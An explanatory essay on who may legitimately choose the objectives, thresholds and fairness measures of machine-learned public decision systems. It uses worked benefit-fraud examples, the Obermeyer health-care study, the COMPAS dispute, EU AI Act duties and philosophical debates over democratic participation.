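# Democratic legitimacy of the goals and training of machine-learned decision systems

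## Where value judgements enter a trained decision system

Public agencies, hospitals, courts, banks and employers use machine-learned decision systems to help decide whom to investigate, treat, release, lend to or hire. A decision system here consists of a trained model and the data, decision rule, staff and procedures that turn the model's outputs into decisions about people. Engineers give a program a large file of past cases, and the program adjusts the model until it does well on a measure that somebody chose, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. This measure, called the learning objective, is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the average error of the model's predictions.

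The debate about the democratic legitimacy of these systems concerns who is entitled to choose a system's objective, how it is trained and how its success is tested. Most of these choices need technical knowledge, but they also settle whose losses count and for how much. Some writers would leave them to elected governments, existing law and the experts who work under them. Others want open public debate, public control of the objectives or a public justification of the whole system, and some would reject certain systems whatever the procedure. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of a system's development for points at which the people affected could decide together, and observes that a small number of decision-makers still make many of the important choices centrally.

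### From a public problem to a column of data

Somebody first has to decide whether to predict anything, and what. Suppose a benefits agency believes it pays some claims wrongly. It could train a model to find the claims most likely to be wrong, use the same records to look for people who claim less than they are owed, or spend the money on clearer forms. Bachmann and colleagues put this decision to authorise a use first on their list. They want a separate decision each time an operator uses an existing system for a new purpose, since people may accept a model for one use and object to it for another.

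Suppose the agency decides to look for wrong claims. It then needs a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, and "wrong" could mean a proven fraud, an overpayment above some sum, or any later correction. A model trained on all corrections will flag people whose forms the agency tends to misread. People roughly agree about which emails are spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, but a firm that wants software to find good employees among its applicants must first invent the category. Defining a good employee as one who is rarely late puts people with long journeys to work at a disadvantage before any training starts.

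The choice of target matters more than it may seem, because it replaces debate about how much each criterion should count. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) illustrate this with college admissions in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A traditional committee debates how much character or hardship should count beside grades. A college that uses what they call predictive optimisation instead picks a target, such as the grades an applicant would get if admitted, and the data then determine how much each criterion counts. Any further aim, such as a student body with varied interests, has to go into the target as well. The usual method is a weighted sum of several outcomes, which soon becomes unwieldy and, they report, is rarely debated robustly.

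They also see some merit in the method. They describe research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. The policymakers may have intended this, but their deliberations seldom gave a reason, and it is hard to reconstruct one afterwards. If the policymakers had been required to name a target for a model, their intention would have been easier to see, at least for anyone with access to the specification.

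Choosing the training data also involves value judgements. Police forces often train models on arrests because they have no record of crimes that nobody saw, but officers are selective about whom they arrest. The benefits agency has a similar difficulty because it knows the truth only about claims that its inspectors have examined. If they concentrated on certain districts in the past, the errors on file will come mostly from those districts. Somebody has to decide whether to pay for a random sample of checks to correct this, which facts about a person the model may use, what to do when two people label the same case differently, and which type of model to use. Bachmann and colleagues concede that the details of choosing a model type are too specialised for most of the public, though people may well care about the consequences, such as whether anyone can explain a decision. Even an ordinary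 criterion such as economy with resources can be made precise in radically different ways. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes this point about scientific models under the name "value specification".

### The loss function and the fairness constraint

Training also needs a rule for how bad each kind of error is. This rule is the loss function, and the training program tries to make its average as small as possible:

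E[l(g(X), Y)]

X is the recorded facts about a person, such as income, household size and earlier claims. Y is the target variable, here 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model is g, and g(X) is its output for that person. The loss function l compares the output with the true outcome and returns a number that is larger for worse errors. E, for "expectation", means the average over the whole population from which the cases come. Nobody has data on the whole population, so the program lowers the average loss over the past cases in its file.

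Averaging is itself a choice. It gives every case the same weight, so a model can do badly for a group that makes up 2% of the cases with little effect on its overall score. A common choice for l is the squared difference between output and outcome. *Classification*, the next chapter of the same textbook, notes that the best possible output under this loss is the true probability that Y is 1 for a person with those recorded facts. Another common choice is a loss of 1 for any error and 0 otherwise. This builds in a strong value judgement, that a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss*, give the example of a judge deciding on bail, for whom jailing an innocent person and releasing someone who reoffends do different amounts of harm, which may also differ between groups. The paper adds that machine learning typically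 assumes the harms are the same.

Developers can add a fairness constraint, which makes the training program accept only models that meet a fairness measure. Such a measure is a statistical condition that compares groups, for example that the false positive rate (the share of correct claims that the system flags) must be the same for men and women. Here too somebody must choose the groups and the measure, since several plausible measures cannot in general all hold at once. Leaving a sensitive attribute such as sex or race out of the data does not avoid the problem. *Classification* explains that many ordinary facts each correlate slightly with the attribute, and together they can reveal it almost as well as including it would.

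### The threshold, with a worked example

A predicted probability is not yet a decision. The agency must choose a threshold, the score above which it acts, in this case by opening a check. Write p for the predicted probability that a claim is wrong, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a needless check) and c_FN for the cost of a missed case, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency checks the claim, it makes an error only when the claim is right, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Checking is at least as good when

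(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general version in which correct decisions may also carry costs. These costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, and only their ratio affects the threshold. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from a fraud would far outweigh the annoyance to a customer.

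Suppose the agency has 1,000 claimants and a model whose probabilities are accurate. The model assigns a 5% risk of a wrong claim to 700 of them, 30% to 200 and 60% to 100. The expected number of wrong claims is 35 + 60 + 60 = 155. The threshold for checking a claim is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 if the agency considers a missed wrong claim as bad as a needless check, and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 if it considers a miss four times as bad.

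| | Miss as bad as a needless check | Miss four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People checked | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong claims found | 60 | 120 |
| Needless checks | 40 | 180 |
| Wrong claims missed | 95 | 35 |
| Checks that find a wrong claim | 60% | 40% |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 865 | 785 |

Both columns use the same model and the same claimants. Changing only the value judgement changes the treatment of 200 people, 140 of whom did nothing wrong.

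Such a decision also doesn't require people to agree exactly on how bad a miss is. The 200 people at 30% risk are checked once a miss counts as at least two and a third times as bad as a needless check, and the 700 at low risk only once it counts as nineteen times as bad. Officials who put the figure at 3 and claimants' groups who put it at 15 would therefore have the system check the same people, whereas anyone who put it at 2 would leave out the 200 at 30% risk.

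In practice, thresholds are often given without such a ratio. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use 0.5. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the explicit reasoning in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, yet clinical guidelines commonly apply one conventional cut-off to all patients. One American guideline recommended considering preventive drugs against breast cancer when a woman's predicted five-year risk was above 0.0166. Under the formula above, that cut-off implies that failing to treat a woman who goes on to develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who does not. This ratio may be sensible, but few patients will have seen it stated.

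The rule assumes that the probabilities are right. According to the guide to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, one can in theory set the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated (about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out positive) and the data are representative and plentiful. Dominitz and Manski show that when a model is badly specified, a threshold that would have been ideal for a correct model can perform poorly. Experts are needed to detect this problem and adjust for it, but their expertise does not determine what the ratio of costs should be.

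The last choice is the success measure, the test by which the operator judges, after training or in use, whether the system works. An agency that reports the share of checks that find something will prefer the threshold of 0.5, where that share is 60%, while one that reports the number of wrong claims found will prefer 0.2. Plain accuracy is a poor guide in either case, because an agency that checked nobody would be right about 845 people in 1,000, more than the 785 in the right-hand column. Accuracy also does not identify a single best system, because two equally accurate models can treat the same person differently.

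Even a careful attempt to assign numbers to errors can produce a flawed measure of success. A well-known set of German credit records came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for any correct decision. Elkan pointed out that this is incoherent, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The mistake happens not to change the threshold for refusing a loan, a one-in-six chance of default, but it distorts the totals the bank would use to judge whether the system is profitable.

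### A disputed target in American health care

The best-known dispute over a target variable concerns a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the model's inputs, scores and learning objective, along with the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample, from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The model used a year of insurance claims to score each patient for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically,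 and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The developers had chosen total medical cost as the target, and the model predicted it well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to understate Black patients' illness, and this one did so even though the developers had excluded race from its inputs.

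Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the size of the gap, not what a hospital could expect from a better model, because the swap relies on knowing how ill each patient was in the year in question, which can't be known in advance. A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could expect. The researchers trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained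 on chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients; its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

Human review made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2%, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. This evidence comes from one hospital, but it gives little reason to hope that doctors or caseworkers will correct a badly chosen target.

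*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper, returns to the case and shows that the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method that can identify which of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) is distorted, using only 1,024 patient records. Tools like this compare targets that somebody has already proposed, but do not settle what the programme is for.

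The goal of the health programme studied by Obermeyer and colleagues was never quite clear. The usual account is that the developers overlooked a flaw in using cost as a convenient proxy for health need. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable in one respect, since the programme existed partly to save money, and the industry as a whole judged such models by how well they predicted cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan go further and suggest that the health system may have wanted only to cut spending, without regard to whose health improved. On that reading, the target matched the goal, and critics should object to the goal. Better data science can repair a mistaken proxy, but settling a contested goal requires someone with the standing to do so.

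### Entitlement to decide

Political philosophers call that standing legitimacy, the entitlement of those in control to make a decision for others. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that researchers studying automated decisions repeatedly confuse legitimacy with other virtues. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who holds a power from how they use it and for what ends. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how a decision-maker acts, and expertise matters because it improves both how they decide and which ends they choose, but none of these shows why one party rather than another should decide. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. You have no right to take over your friend's bank account, even if you are an excellent investor who cares about them and would manage the funds scrupulously.

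At the benefits agency, a software contractor might choose the threshold of 0.2, and the system might predict very accurately and treat every group of claimants alike. The claimants are decision subjects, the people about whom the system decides. They could accept every figure in the table above and still ask why the contractor was the one setting the threshold.

The example of the friend has a weakness, because your friend has an obvious claim to manage their own money, whereas nobody has a private claim to set the error rate of a public agency. Someone has to decide for everyone, and it is less strange to think that competence should affect who that is. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this view because, they say, good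 results don't answer the complaint that some people are ruling others who are supposed to be their equals. They accept that results can justify an act without making the actor legitimate. For example, the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. They also accept that unfair treatment can destroy legitimacy where power was granted on the condition that it be used fairly.

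Public acceptance is a separate matter. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber often call an institution legitimate if people believe that it is, and by that definition a survey can settle whether it is legitimate. But people can be wrong, as they were about Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect this mistake to be more common with automated decisions, because operators often keep their systems secret, numbers look objective, and people stop questioning services they use every day. They still think acceptance matters, because an operator needs it to stay in business and campaigners can threaten to take it away.

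In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "legitimacy" somewhat differently, to mean whether it is morally justifiable to use machine learning at all for a given purpose. They hold that this question comes before any question about fairness between groups. If the police are using facial analysis to oppress people, making it equally accurate for every race is no improvement. Stone and Mittelstadt agree about the order but fault the textbook for letting the answer depend on predictive accuracy and on whether the target serves an acceptable goal, which they regard as questions about how and what. The criticism seems fair as far as it goes, but the textbook's question is still worth keeping separate from theirs, because people might have every right to decide on a system that is a bad idea, or no right to decide on one that is a good idea.

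In most trained systems, several parties share power. The agency's staff use the scores, but the specialists and firms that built the model have already chosen much of what the scores mean. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that an existing lawful power, such as an employer's power to hire or an insurer's to set premiums, needs no new justification just because a computer is involved. They think a new relation of power does need one. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score for defendants that American courts bought from the company Northpointe. It gave a private firm influence over who stays in jail before trial, which had been a matter for the state, and it changed how judges reached their decisions.

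## The view that existing law, elected government and experts are enough

The simplest answer to the claimants is that the people who already run the benefits system should set the threshold. A legislature votes for the benefits and decides who is eligible. Ministers and officials decide how to administer them, with advice from specialists on matters such as whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Courts can overturn unlawful decisions, and voters can remove the government. A contractor who sets the threshold on the officials' instructions is then in the same position as an accountant who works for them. Tax authorities have always had to choose whose returns to audit, and few people think each choice needs a public meeting.

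An elected government answers to everyone, including taxpayers who never attend a consultation. It can also weigh the cost of extra checks against other uses of the money, which a panel that meets to discuss one model can't easily do.

### Good results and lawful powers

Defenders can also appeal to results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, the extent to which a government's choices reflect what the people want, from output legitimacy, the extent to which it solves their common problems. Most democracies rely on both. On this account, an agency that finds more wrong claims with fewer needless checks gains some legitimacy, even if no claimant helped to design its model. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites the philosopher Holm's stronger claim that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of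 algorithms that help decide which patients to refer.

Wielinga and Buijsman object that an argument from outcomes has to assume certain goals. This matters little where people agree on what a good result is, as they may for some medical referrals. They may disagree about the benefits agency, where one threshold finds more wrong claims and the other leads to fewer needless checks. Good results can show that the agency is competent, but only after somebody has decided which results are good. The political scientist König also worries that the state could, over the longer term, drift into a kind of "democratic paternalism" if citizens accept unaccountable uses of AI because they are convenient and efficient.

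Good results may not satisfy the public either. Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. A step-by-step explanation of the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman think people valued being heard, but they admit that participants may instead have become convinced that no better division was available. The experiment also measured only people's opinions of the procedure, so it does not show whether the procedure was legitimate.

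Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defend the legal side of this view in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), where they test the use of machine learning by US federal agencies against four bodies of legal doctrine. Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. They see little difficulty here, because training a model requires a precise objective, which officials still choose. Under due process, courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden a better procedure would place on the government, and an accurate model may well lower the risk of error. Equal protection mainly forbids deliberate discrimination, which is hard to prove against officials who trained a model to predict a legitimate outcome. Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions, and a court can set aside arbitrary ones. Coglianese and Lehr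 think an agency can meet this duty by disclosing the model's purpose, objective and test results, without accounting for every calculation.

They recognise that officials will have to put numbers on value judgements they could previously leave vague. Their argument about what agencies may lawfully do is convincing, at least in America. It is a weaker answer to the claimants, because the same doctrine would probably permit either threshold. A model like the one in the health-care dispute, which left out race and predicted cost accurately, might also have passed much of this scrutiny. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk criticises purely legal standards for these decisions as part of a wider case for public justification.

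### Five objections to wider participation

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich 2022) is the best-known philosophical case against going further. Himmelreich opposes direct and broad participation, in which more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He still wants democracy to apply to AI, and would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, disagree with much of his argument but share his doubts about involving everyone. They would involve representative groups instead.

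Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) offer a general reply to this kind of scepticism in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight "traps", arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceived. They accept that democratisation may well have drawbacks, and warn only against dismissing it too early and for the wrong reasons. Himmelreich's objections therefore still need to be assessed individually.

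Himmelreich argues that participation takes so many resources that it produces injustices of its own. The most marginalised people often lack the time, money and connections to take part, or the freedom to organise, so a process that is open to all can give more influence to people who already have some. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that many people who deal with an unemployment-benefits agency are unable to work, and so can't do the work of a representative either. They suggest paying participants, finding other ways to represent those who can't attend, and asking people to govern systems rather than design them, which takes less effort. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes spending more on consultation for riskier systems. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern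 as Himmelreich about the burden on citizens, and proposes indirect democratic oversight, along with easier ways for people to contest decisions about themselves.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the public is asked to decide. Nobody could consult the public about every setting in a model. But the benefits agency's choice between the two thresholds depended only on how much worse it is to miss a wrong claim than to make a needless check. A small paid panel could consider that question without designing anything. The objection rules out mass participation in technical work, but it is much weaker against proposals as limited as this one.

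Himmelreich also calls broad participation morally myopic because the public overlooks things and the process creates moral problems of its own. People discussing a fraud model, for instance, might talk at length about false accusations and forget those who never claim what they are owed. Supporters of participation also recognise such problems. Wielinga and Buijsman, drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, describe members of marginalised groups who join a committee and end up mainly helping a system's owner introduce it more smoothly. *The urban right to AI* accepts that organised interests can capture participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion.

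In her essay *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers the related complaint that democracies decide badly. She grants that they are slow and vulnerable to misinformation, and that polarised societies may ignore expert advice. But she thinks control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse, and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions, starting with the journalists and activists who keep the public informed. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave AI to the companies that make it, but it does not fully answer Himmelreich, whose alternative is better public administration. Trained officials may well notice a group that a public meeting would forget, though the health-care case suggests they can forget one too. The objection is therefore more a reason to have experts check the public's decisions than to exclude the public.

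Many calls to democratise AI respond to particular injustices, such as discriminatory hiring software, and Himmelreich doubts that democracy is the right remedy for them. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that Himmelreich argues mainly from two conceptions of democracy, one based mostly on competitive elections and the other on the fair counting of preferences. Both guarantee formal equality but set no moral standard for the outcome, and majority rule can exclude the people who suffer the injustice. Only about one in eight of the patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues compared were Black, so a vote among those patients would not have guaranteed a better target.

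Lin thinks there are better prospects for deliberative mini-publics, groups of randomly selected people who learn about an issue and discuss it with the help of moderators. Some studies suggest that they reduce power imbalances among participants. But Lin also asks who would choose their questions, and whether governments would follow their advice only when it suited them. Wielinga and Buijsman expect a process that gives oppressed groups effective representation to help with discrimination, though they admit there may be better ways to tackle it. They would want such a process even if it didn't improve results, because they think people should help decide the conditions they live under. Himmelreich's objection therefore works against majority voting and against anyone who promises that participation will cure discrimination, but it has little force against people who claim a say as a matter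 of right.

Himmelreich denies that AI gives people any new right to democratic legitimation. He accepts that an institution may need such legitimation because it coerces people, affects their lives pervasively, or involves them in a shared system of cooperation, but he thinks AI does none of these things by itself. A benefits agency's fraud model is coercive only because the agency already had coercive powers, and the model's wider effects come from the institution and society around it.

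Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. This seems to stretch the word too far. Nobody can opt out of electricity or accountancy either, and few people think every technical choice in those fields needs its own democratic process. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better example in search engines and social media feeds, whose enormous influence depends on their algorithms. No institution had that influence before. They also argue that the fraud-detection systems used by public agencies are plainly coercive and so meet Himmelreich's own test. He can answer that an elected government already controls these agencies. Whether that is enough depends on whether the government's control extends to the choices inside the model.

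The same issue decides whether he is right that democratising AI is redundant because legislatures, regulators and courts already govern it. Some supporters of participation partly agree with him. *Power to the People?* (2022), for example, accepts that democratic institutions and laws are better placed than participation to codify some norms. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that any law leaves many important choices open. If a law permitted only generative AI that watermarks its output, it would be odd to say that the public had thereby decided that firms may replace translators with AI as long as the translations carry a watermark.

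Their example shows that there is a gap but not who should fill it, and legislators have always left gaps for officials to fill. Lin gives a reason to distrust this arrangement, citing research that American policy responds more to industry and the highest earners than to the working and middle classes. But as Lin acknowledges, this problem is not specific to AI, and a panel on one algorithm would do little to fix it. Himmelreich's objection is still strong if someone who answers to voters actually makes the choices that the law leaves open.

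### How agencies acquire their systems

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies often buy machine-learned systems without anyone deliberating over the policy choices built into them. When an agency adopts a new rule, it normally has to assemble evidence and give reasons, and in many cases it must publish a draft and consider the public's comments. When it buys software, it follows procurement rules, which mainly concern price and fair competition between suppliers. A machine-learned system arrives with a target, a loss function and often a threshold already built in. These choices would have counted as policy if officials had written them down, but they take effect through a purchase, sometimes without the officials knowing there was anything to decide. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy,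 with reasons on the record and public involvement, and to use systems whose built-in judgements staff can see and contest.

A small detail in a contract can settle a value judgement. Suppose the benefits agency invites bids for a system that gets at least 85% of its decisions right. With the 1,000 claimants described earlier, a threshold of 0.5 gets 86.5% right and a threshold of 0.2 gets 78.5%. The requirement therefore rules out the lower threshold and the value judgement behind it. A purchasing officer might have chosen 85% only because it sounded demanding.

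There is some evidence that real agencies work like this. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities by Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn (2021), which found that civil servants developed such systems at their own discretion, often without a policy decision by the government. They conclude that these systems dominate citizens, meaning that the systems shape what people can do without giving them any part in the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system would not dominate people if an elected government had ordered it, though it could still oppress groups the government had not listened to. They therefore concede a good deal to the view that elected government is enough, provided that elected politicians actually take the decision.

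Zimmermann's example is police software from the American company Palantir. Several German states use it under names that don't reveal its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. She argues that agreements like these often get no public attention, and wants procedures for public input before governments sign them. If a government built such a system itself, it would avoid the foreign supplier, but the system could still contain hidden policy, as the Dutch research shows.

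Automation can also weaken the controls that Himmelreich relies on. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that replacing civil servants with AI threatens a central commitment of democratic administration, which is that officials use their judgement, give reasons and answer for the result. Systems that work from statistical regularities can obscure who is responsible and mishandle unusual cases. The article therefore treats which decisions an agency may standardise as a constitutional question.

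Himmelreich could accept most of this, since he wants administration to become more democratic. Requiring a minister to approve the ratio of costs, or a legislative committee to examine large contracts, would fit his proposal well without needing a citizens' panel. The evidence on procurement instead undermines the more complacent position that voters' control over officials already extends to the system's objective.

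### Current duties to assess and consult

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed of the new duties. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how most systems that the Act classes as high-risk would affect fundamental rights before first using them. These include systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Banks and insurers have the same duty when they use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

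The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific harms those groups risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The organisation then notifies a regulator of the results. An agency that did this conscientiously would have to think about needless checks, but it would not have to state the learning objective, the loss function or the ratio of costs behind its threshold, or consult anyone. The Act mentions consultation only in its preamble, which says that organisations "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society.

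Elsewhere, the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation that records, among other things, "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explains the main design choices. Regulators can demand this documentation. Claimants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but the Act gives them no right to see the documentation. The Act leaves the choice of learning objective to the developer and its customers.

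Much of the Act's detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write and firms can follow to show that they comply. In *From technology to democracy*, Unver describes the Act's approach as technocratic and examines whether these standards, voluntary codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) leave room for participation, deliberation and accountability. People who trust experts under an elected legislature see specialists writing the standards as a strength. But in doing so, the specialists may also settle value judgements that the legislators never discussed.

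The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more member states than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, which must have measures to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake, "where appropriate". Article 19 adds that each state must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate". This duty is broader than anything in Article 27 of the AI Act, but much looser. A government could plausibly meet it by holding a national debate about AI in general that never covered the benefits agency's model or how much weight a needless check should carry.

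## The view that open public debate is part of fairness

Many computer scientists treat fairness as a technical problem. They take an agreed definition of fairness and build a model that meets it while losing as little accuracy as possible. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the choice of definition is a political question and that the technical work comes second. His argument has five steps:

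1. Popular fairness measures conflict, so a system cannot in general satisfy all of them.
2. Each measure favours different people, so choosing one benefits some at the expense of others.
3. Reasonable people disagree about which measure matters most, and about how much accuracy to give up for it.
4. Those whom a decision significantly affects ought to have a say in it.
5. A fair choice of measure therefore needs a fair public procedure, in which people give reasons and respond to them.

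Steps 1 and 2 rest largely on arithmetic. The later steps are philosophical, and easier to dispute.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose the benefits agency wants its checks to be fair between two groups of claimants. It might want a check to be equally likely to find a wrong claim in either group. It might also want people with correct claims to run the same risk of a needless check, and wrong claims to have the same chance of slipping through. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that a system cannot in general do all of this when wrong claims are more common in one group than in the other. The proof uses one equation, which holds for any group:

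FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that are wrong. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of checks that find a wrong claim. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of wrong claims that the system misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N claimants, pN claims are wrong, and the system finds (1 − FNR) × pN of them. If 60% of checks find a wrong claim, there are 40 needless checks for every 60 successful ones. In general, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV needless checks for each successful one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of wrong claims found gives the number of needless checks, and dividing that by the number of correct claims, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

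Now let PPV be 0.6 and FNR be 0.4 in both groups. If half the claims in group A are wrong, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4. If a fifth of the claims in group B are wrong, its rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1. Counting 1,000 people in each group gives the same answer:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong claims found | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong claims missed | 200 | 80 |
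| People checked | 500 | 200 |
| Needless checks | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Correct claims that the system flags | 40% | 10% |

Someone with a correct claim is four times as likely to face a needless check in group A as in group B, although checks are equally reliable in both groups. The agency could reduce the share of people with correct claims in group A who are checked to 10%, and still find a wrong claim in 60% of its checks there, but only by checking just 125 people and missing 425 of the 500 wrong claims. Or it could let the reliability of checks differ between the groups. The conflict between equal reliability and equal rates of needless checks goes away if wrong claims are equally common in both groups, or in extreme cases such as a system that never makes a needless check.

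Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose scores match the actual risk in both groups, so that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in each. Then the two groups cannot have the same average score both among people with correct claims and among people with wrong claims, unless wrong claims are equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect.

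### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score for defendants. ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept only the pretrial scores and looked for new arrests over the following two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels those above 4 medium or high. The journalists counted these as predictions that the person would reoffend.

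| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (p) | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest among those with higher scores (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Low scores among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Higher scores among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be scored as higher risk. The company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argues that a given score implies about the same risk whatever the defendant's race, and the PPV row roughly supports this.

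Most of the gap between the false positive rates in ProPublica's data, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, comes from the difference in base rates. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that an error in ProPublica's data processing had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affects the PPV but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it would not have ended the argument. Using a different threshold would not have ended it either. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at that threshold too.

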